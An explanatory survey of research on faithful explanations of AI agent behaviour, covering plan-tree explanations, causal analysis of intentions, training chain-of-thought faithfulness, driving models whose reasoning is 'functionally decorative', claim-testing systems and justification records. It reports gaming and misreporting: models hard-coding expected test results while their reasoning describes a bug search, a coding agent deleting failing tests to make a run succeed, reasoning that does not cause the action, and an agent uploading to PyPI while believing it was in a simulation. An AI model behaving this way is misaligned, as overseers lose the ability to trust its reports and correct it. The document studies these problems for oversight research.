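- Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

The answer has six factors. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

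The answer leaves out the agent's belief that it had money, because having money made the shop possible but didn't lead the agent to choose the kitchen. If the agent had had no money, the answer would have cited that instead of the preference. The algorithm also leaves out conditions that the agent's own earlier steps brought about, so an agent doesn't explain buying coffee by saying that it was at the shop. If the agent considers its options in a fixed order, the algorithm cites failed conditions only for options that came before the chosen one. This is the right rule for the loan program that stops at a flagged postcode, because that program should never cite a check it didn't reach.

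Every belief in the answer appears in the program that produced the action, so the design satisfies the ancestor reading of the requirement. It usually does more than that reading requires, but not always. An agent that prefers kitchen coffee to Ann's would have gone to the kitchen even if she had been in, yet the algorithm would still cite her absence, because it lists every alternative whose condition failed. The valuings have a similar weakness. The algorithm infers that the agent preferred kitchen coffee because it chose the kitchen when the shop was available, so an agent that picked at random would report a preference it didn't have. Engineers can reduce this problem by storing the values behind each preference in the tree, which Winikoff says is straightforward.

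People often want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two factors: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. It omits every factor above the point in the tree where the two options diverge. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of these contrastive answers stayed about the same once full answers exceeded ten factors.

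Winikoff also tested these answers on people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. After filtering, the study had 104 participants, who saw full answers, contrastive answers or none. They preferred contrastive answers in two of the six scenarios and full answers in two, with no clear preference in the others. Contrastive answers produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive answers, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. With no answer, it was 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people who saw no answer were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read a full one.

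All of these explanations came from the system's actual plan tree, so people don't necessarily trust an explanation that describes the causes accurately. A contrastive answer can also address the wrong contrast. One such answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Most participants preferred the full answer in that case, perhaps because tossing hadn't occurred to them.

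The main drawback of this design is limited coverage, because somebody has to write the tree. An engineer might let a language model fill in some of the conditions, such as whether a test is out of date. The tree then guarantees that the model's answer affected the action, but not that the model reached that answer honestly. In the tasks in *Breaking the Chain*, for example, models often ignored edits to their own rubrics, although a fixed rule, such as adding up the rubric's scores, determined the correct decision. If ordinary code did the adding, the mark would always follow from the scores. But a model could still decide to fail a student first and then choose low scores to produce that result.

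### Tracing an action back to a request

Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation helped cause its upload to PyPI, but its wish to finish the task had probably helped cause the belief. An explanation that stops at the belief misses this. Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, offers a way to go further back. It uses the situation calculus, a logic in which every change results from a named action. The definitions are roughly these:

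- An action directly causes an effect if it made the effect true and nothing later undid it.
- An action indirectly causes an effect if it made a direct cause possible, or created the circumstances in which the direct cause had that effect.
- An action explains an effect if it caused the effect, or if it caused the intention behind some other action that explains the effect.

In Khan's example, a rescue drone intends to reach its destination by way of location A. A controller tells the drone that there is a thunderstorm at A and asks it to visit B, and the drone flies to B. The direct cause of the visit is that the drone flew there, which is true but useless as an explanation. The drone flew there because it intended to visit B, and the controller's request caused that intention, so the request explains the visit. The analysis could continue with the intention behind the request.

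In *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, Rostamigiv and Khan (2023) state that the controller's request was the only cause of the drone's intention to visit B. Their drones adopt whatever goal the controller requests, so this one would have intended to visit B even without the storm warning. The storm may explain why the controller made the request, but most people would have wrongly cited it as the drone's reason.

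This method meets a strong version of the requirement because it counts only actual causes, and an action that comes too late to change anything is never one. But it assumes that a separate module can do the hardest step, identifying the intention behind each action, and Khan treats that module as a black box. A belief-desire-intention agent could look up its intention, but for a language model, finding the intention is most of the problem. Rostamigiv and Khan also restrict the method to actions with predictable effects that everyone can observe, in a known order.

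### A report that the agent has to read

Neural agents have no list of beliefs to look up, but engineers can train them to produce one. A decoder is a component that translates a network's internal state into a readable report. An ordinary decoder reveals what information the state contains, not what the agent uses, because nothing in the agent depends on the report. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, set out to change this at DeepMind. They distinguish two standards:

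- Correlational faithfulness is how well the agent's behaviour matches its report.
- Causal faithfulness is how well the behaviour matches a new report after someone has changed it.

The obvious fix is to feed the report back to the agent as an input. That barely helped, because the report contained only what the agent's memory already held, so the agent had no reason to use it. Roy and colleagues therefore made the agent need it. During training they sometimes replaced the agent's memory with one from earlier in the same episode, but kept the current report:

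new memory = f(new observation, current report, earlier memory)

The agent then had to catch up using the report. One version of the training rewarded the agent for doing well after the switch. A second trained it to rebuild the memory it would have had without the switch, and a third trained it to behave as it would have without the switch.

The researchers tried this in a virtual building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room held a duck with a nonsense tag, such as "gavagai", and the agent had to collect the duck with a given tag. The tags had only a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials, so remembering their locations helped the agent. The report listed the room where the agent believed each tag was. To test causal faithfulness, they inserted a report that placed the wanted tag in a random room, then checked whether the agent went there.

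The agent with an ordinary decoder followed the inserted report no more often than chance, and feeding the report back raised this rate only slightly. All three versions of self-talk raised the rate substantially, and every agent earned a similarly high reward on the task. When the report was a sentence about a single tag, the effect was weaker, and the memory-rebuilding version hardly worked.

However, Roy and colleagues had to wipe the agent's memory whenever they changed its report, so the test shows that the report can direct the agent once its memory is gone. When its memory is intact, the agent might still rely on that instead of the report. The wipe also means that the report must contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour, which is feasible for four ducks but hardly for a software project. The researchers also trained the reports against the true positions of the ducks,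 which they knew because they had built the world. For most of what a coding agent would have to report, nobody has a similar set of correct answers to train against.

### Closing the shortcut past the reasoning

Language models already take their own reports as input when they answer, because the chain of thought is in the context. But they have the same redundancy problem as the agent with the ducks. The original question is also in the context, so a model can answer from the question alone, without using its reasoning.

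Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, try to make the reasoning the only route from question to answer. Besides ordinary examples, they train the model on three special kinds:

- The question is the same, but the reasoning leads to a different answer. The model must give the different answer.
- The question contains a misleading hint, but the reasoning is the original. The model must keep the original answer.
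- The question is missing. The model must answer from the reasoning alone.

Then, when the model writes its answer, the program blocks attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier text) from the answer to the question. In experiments on three models and four benchmarks, this improved faithfulness by an average of 37% relative to the strongest alternatives, and accuracy was competitive. The tests of faithfulness included replacing the reasoning with dots and cutting it short.

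Blocking attention doesn't fully close the shortcut. The model processed its reasoning while it could still see the question, so the internal activity at those positions can carry information that the words don't express. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the reasoning, but a user sees only the words. Deleting the question and having the model reread its reasoning from scratch would remove the hidden information, but when Wang and colleagues tried this, they got lower accuracy and lower faithfulness scores.

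Reasoning can also determine an answer by stating it. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained from the start to answer from its reasoning alone might write reasoning that just reveals the answer. If a coding agent's entire reasoning were "I should delete this test", its action could depend completely on that sentence, yet the agent would have given no reason for it. The first kind of special example also teaches the model to follow reasoning to a wrong answer, when a user might prefer it to notice the mistake.

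Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, intervene only while the model is learning, and let it run normally afterwards. They want reasoning to have three properties:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

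Necessity is close to the causal relevance requirement, while completeness forbids omissions. One of the paper's training tasks gives a model faulty code and the tests it must pass. The model can cheat by hard-coding the expected results while its reasoning describes a search for the bug. The paper's methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning, which helps a person who reads it, although the model is still cheating.

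Two of their four methods can't use the standard fast implementation of attention, and the extra computation grows with the square of the text's length. Measurement is also difficult. One of their measures of necessity wrongly ranked a model that acknowledged 54.3% of the hints it followed above one that acknowledged 89.4%. Using that measure as a training reward might make a model less open.

Other methods train how a model describes itself rather than how it reaches its answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would do with altered inputs. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour improved substantially. This resembles the earlier work on training models to report their own weights. Its researchers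 knew of no such training that had carried over to an entirely different setting.

### Cars that say one thing and do another

Some self-driving systems write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so mismatches between the two are easy to see. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model could see the road or the car's recent motion. The paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative" and concludes that the models produce it alongside the path, not as a step towards it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a control that uses text of the same length but with no content, to test whether a model needs any text at all.

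Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, start from a strict definition of faithful reasoning. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, and nothing in the camera image may pull it back into its lane. They consider this impractical to train for directly, so they train for consistency instead. Their planner describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then plans a path. A piece of reasoning counts as consistent only if all five of these pairs fit together:

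- the camera image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

A critic model called Pinocchio, which learned from judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores each pair. The planner earns reward for high scores and for staying close to the path an expert driver took. After training on about 100,000 American scenes, the researchers tested it on about 20,000 German ones, along with versions trained on other rewards:

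| What the training rewarded | Path error | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (the starting model) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning that predicts the path | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Response to swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio's scores and accurate paths | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's planner was the most consistent, but its paths were about 4% less accurate than the best. Rewarding reasoning for predicting the path left the planner slightly less consistent than the starting model. Rewards that appear to measure dependence may not do so, because text can predict an action very well without fitting the scene or supporting the action.

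The 61.4% figure may partly reflect the planner learning what Gemini approves of, because Gemini both supplied the judgments that trained the critic and graded the final results. Four people checked 100 examples, and Gemini agreed with their majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the pair. Those are good rates for a judge, but models tend to learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training. More importantly, Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its path another way, so consistency doesn't show that the reasoning caused the path. The version trained on swapped reasoning came closest to training for a causal link, but it was hardly more consistent than the version trained on accurate paths alone. Its path may have come to depend more on its reasoning, but this measure would not detect that.

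They also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Pinocchio's planner met the strictest standard, in which the reasoning recognises the hazard and the path responds accordingly, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five scenes against three. Pinocchio's planned path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, while its reasoning recognised the hazard in 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded to a hazard that the reasoning did not recognise. The camera image evidently still influenced the path without going through the reasoning.

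### Testing each claim before giving it

A developer can also leave the agent's decisions alone and restrict what it may say about them. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system, FAX, in which a language model explains the behaviour of a separate agent. It works in five steps:

1. Draft an explanation with the usual tools, including ones that only estimate which inputs mattered.
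2. Split the draft into claims specific enough to test.
3. For each doubtful claim, plan up to three tests that could prove it wrong.
4. Run the tests by editing the agent's situation and observing what the agent does.
5. Keep the claims that survive, remove or rewrite those that fail, and omit the unresolved ones or mark them as uncertain.

For example, a draft might include the claim that an agent in the game Crafter made a stone pickaxe because it was trying to gather iron. To test this, the system removes the iron from the scene. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.

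The researchers tested explanations of three agents, which they had trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model derived five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations. The researchers then ran the agent to measure the share that came true, which they call simulation faithfulness. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing method, a dashboard of raw tool results. Without its testing steps, FAX scored 0.17. A version that reflected on its draft but ran no tests scored 0.18, so reflection without testing barely helped. The untested explanations were just as fluent and relevant as the tested ones.

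Even with testing, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The score also depends on what an explanation claims, since one that makes a few simple claims is tested on easier predictions. Kim and colleagues didn't compare FAX with a system that could run the same number of experiments without aiming them at particular claims. On three standard datasets, including one for credit risk, FAX scored 0.70, while a language model with no tools scored 0.74 by relying on general knowledge. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important input and retrained the classifier, that general knowledge became less useful and FAX scored higher.

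FAX comes closest to enforcing the causal relevance requirement as worded, because it removes reasons that fail a causal test. But it mostly applies the but-for test, which would reject all three reasons for refusing the second loan applicant. To keep any of them, the system would have to test combinations of changes, which quickly grow in number. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the testing steps, and it needs a situation that someone can edit and replay. A coding agent could meet that last condition by copying the project, updating the disputed test and rerunning its own decision before telling the user why it deleted the test.

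### Records and permits

When nobody can rerun a decision, a reviewer has to rely on records. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, store each of an agent's beliefs as a triple:

b = (φ, J, τ)

Here φ is the content of the belief, J is the set of evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it, and τ is the time the agent derived it. For the coding agent, φ might be "this test is out of date", and J might include a link to the change that removed the feature. If it turns out that someone had restored the feature, the system can find and withdraw every later belief that depended on the mistake.

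The times show that the agent already had a belief when it acted, which satisfies the weakest reading of the requirement. The links are meant to show causal relevance, but they can't establish it on their own. After the action, the system picks out the part of the prompt that was causally relevant to it and records this part as J. Intervention studies struggle to identify such causes, and He and Yu's design assumes that the links are correct. If a language model chooses the links by rereading the log, they are post-hoc justifications. The evidence for the design so far comes from preliminary simulations.

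*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record of what an agent claimed, what evidence it offered, what someone tested and what verdict followed. Chang and Chang accept that a model can write a plausible chain of reasoning that didn't cause its answer, and they compare their record to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft. But they also forbid any lasting change without a record. In their example, a model confidently predicts that a flood rescue plan will work, although its own support scores are poor. The system holds the plan back, sends a drone to inspect the area and then approves a different route. They don't present this example as a test of performance.

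*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) takes the same idea further with a "justification proof". Before an agent can do anything high-stakes, the system must assemble a file with five parts: the proposed change, the relevant facts, the policies that apply, the level of risk and the limits of any permission. To justify shutting down a server, for example, the file must include the server's traffic, its owner and what depends on it, not just the claim that it appears unused. Independent evaluators then approve or reject the file, and if they approve it, the agent gets temporary permission for that one action. He and Yu specify that the file is neither an explanation nor a transcript of the agent's reasoning, and that it excludes the model's hidden state.

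The reasons recorded in these files can also be causes of the action. If the evaluators would have refused permission without a given fact, that fact is a but-for cause of the action, just as the Justice Department's letter may have been a but-for cause of the census question. Suppose a coding agent can delete a test only after evaluators confirm that it is out of date. The agent can then truthfully say that the deletion went ahead because the test was out of date. The system as a whole meets a strong version of the requirement, but the work is slower and everyone has to trust the evaluators.

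The file doesn't establish why the agent proposed the deletion. It would look the same if the agent had only wanted to make the run succeed. But He and Yu also require a record of every proposal, including the rejected ones. If those records show that the agent asked to delete every failing test, current or out of date, but never an out-of-date test that passed, then it fairly clearly wanted to make the run succeed, even though every approved file is in order.
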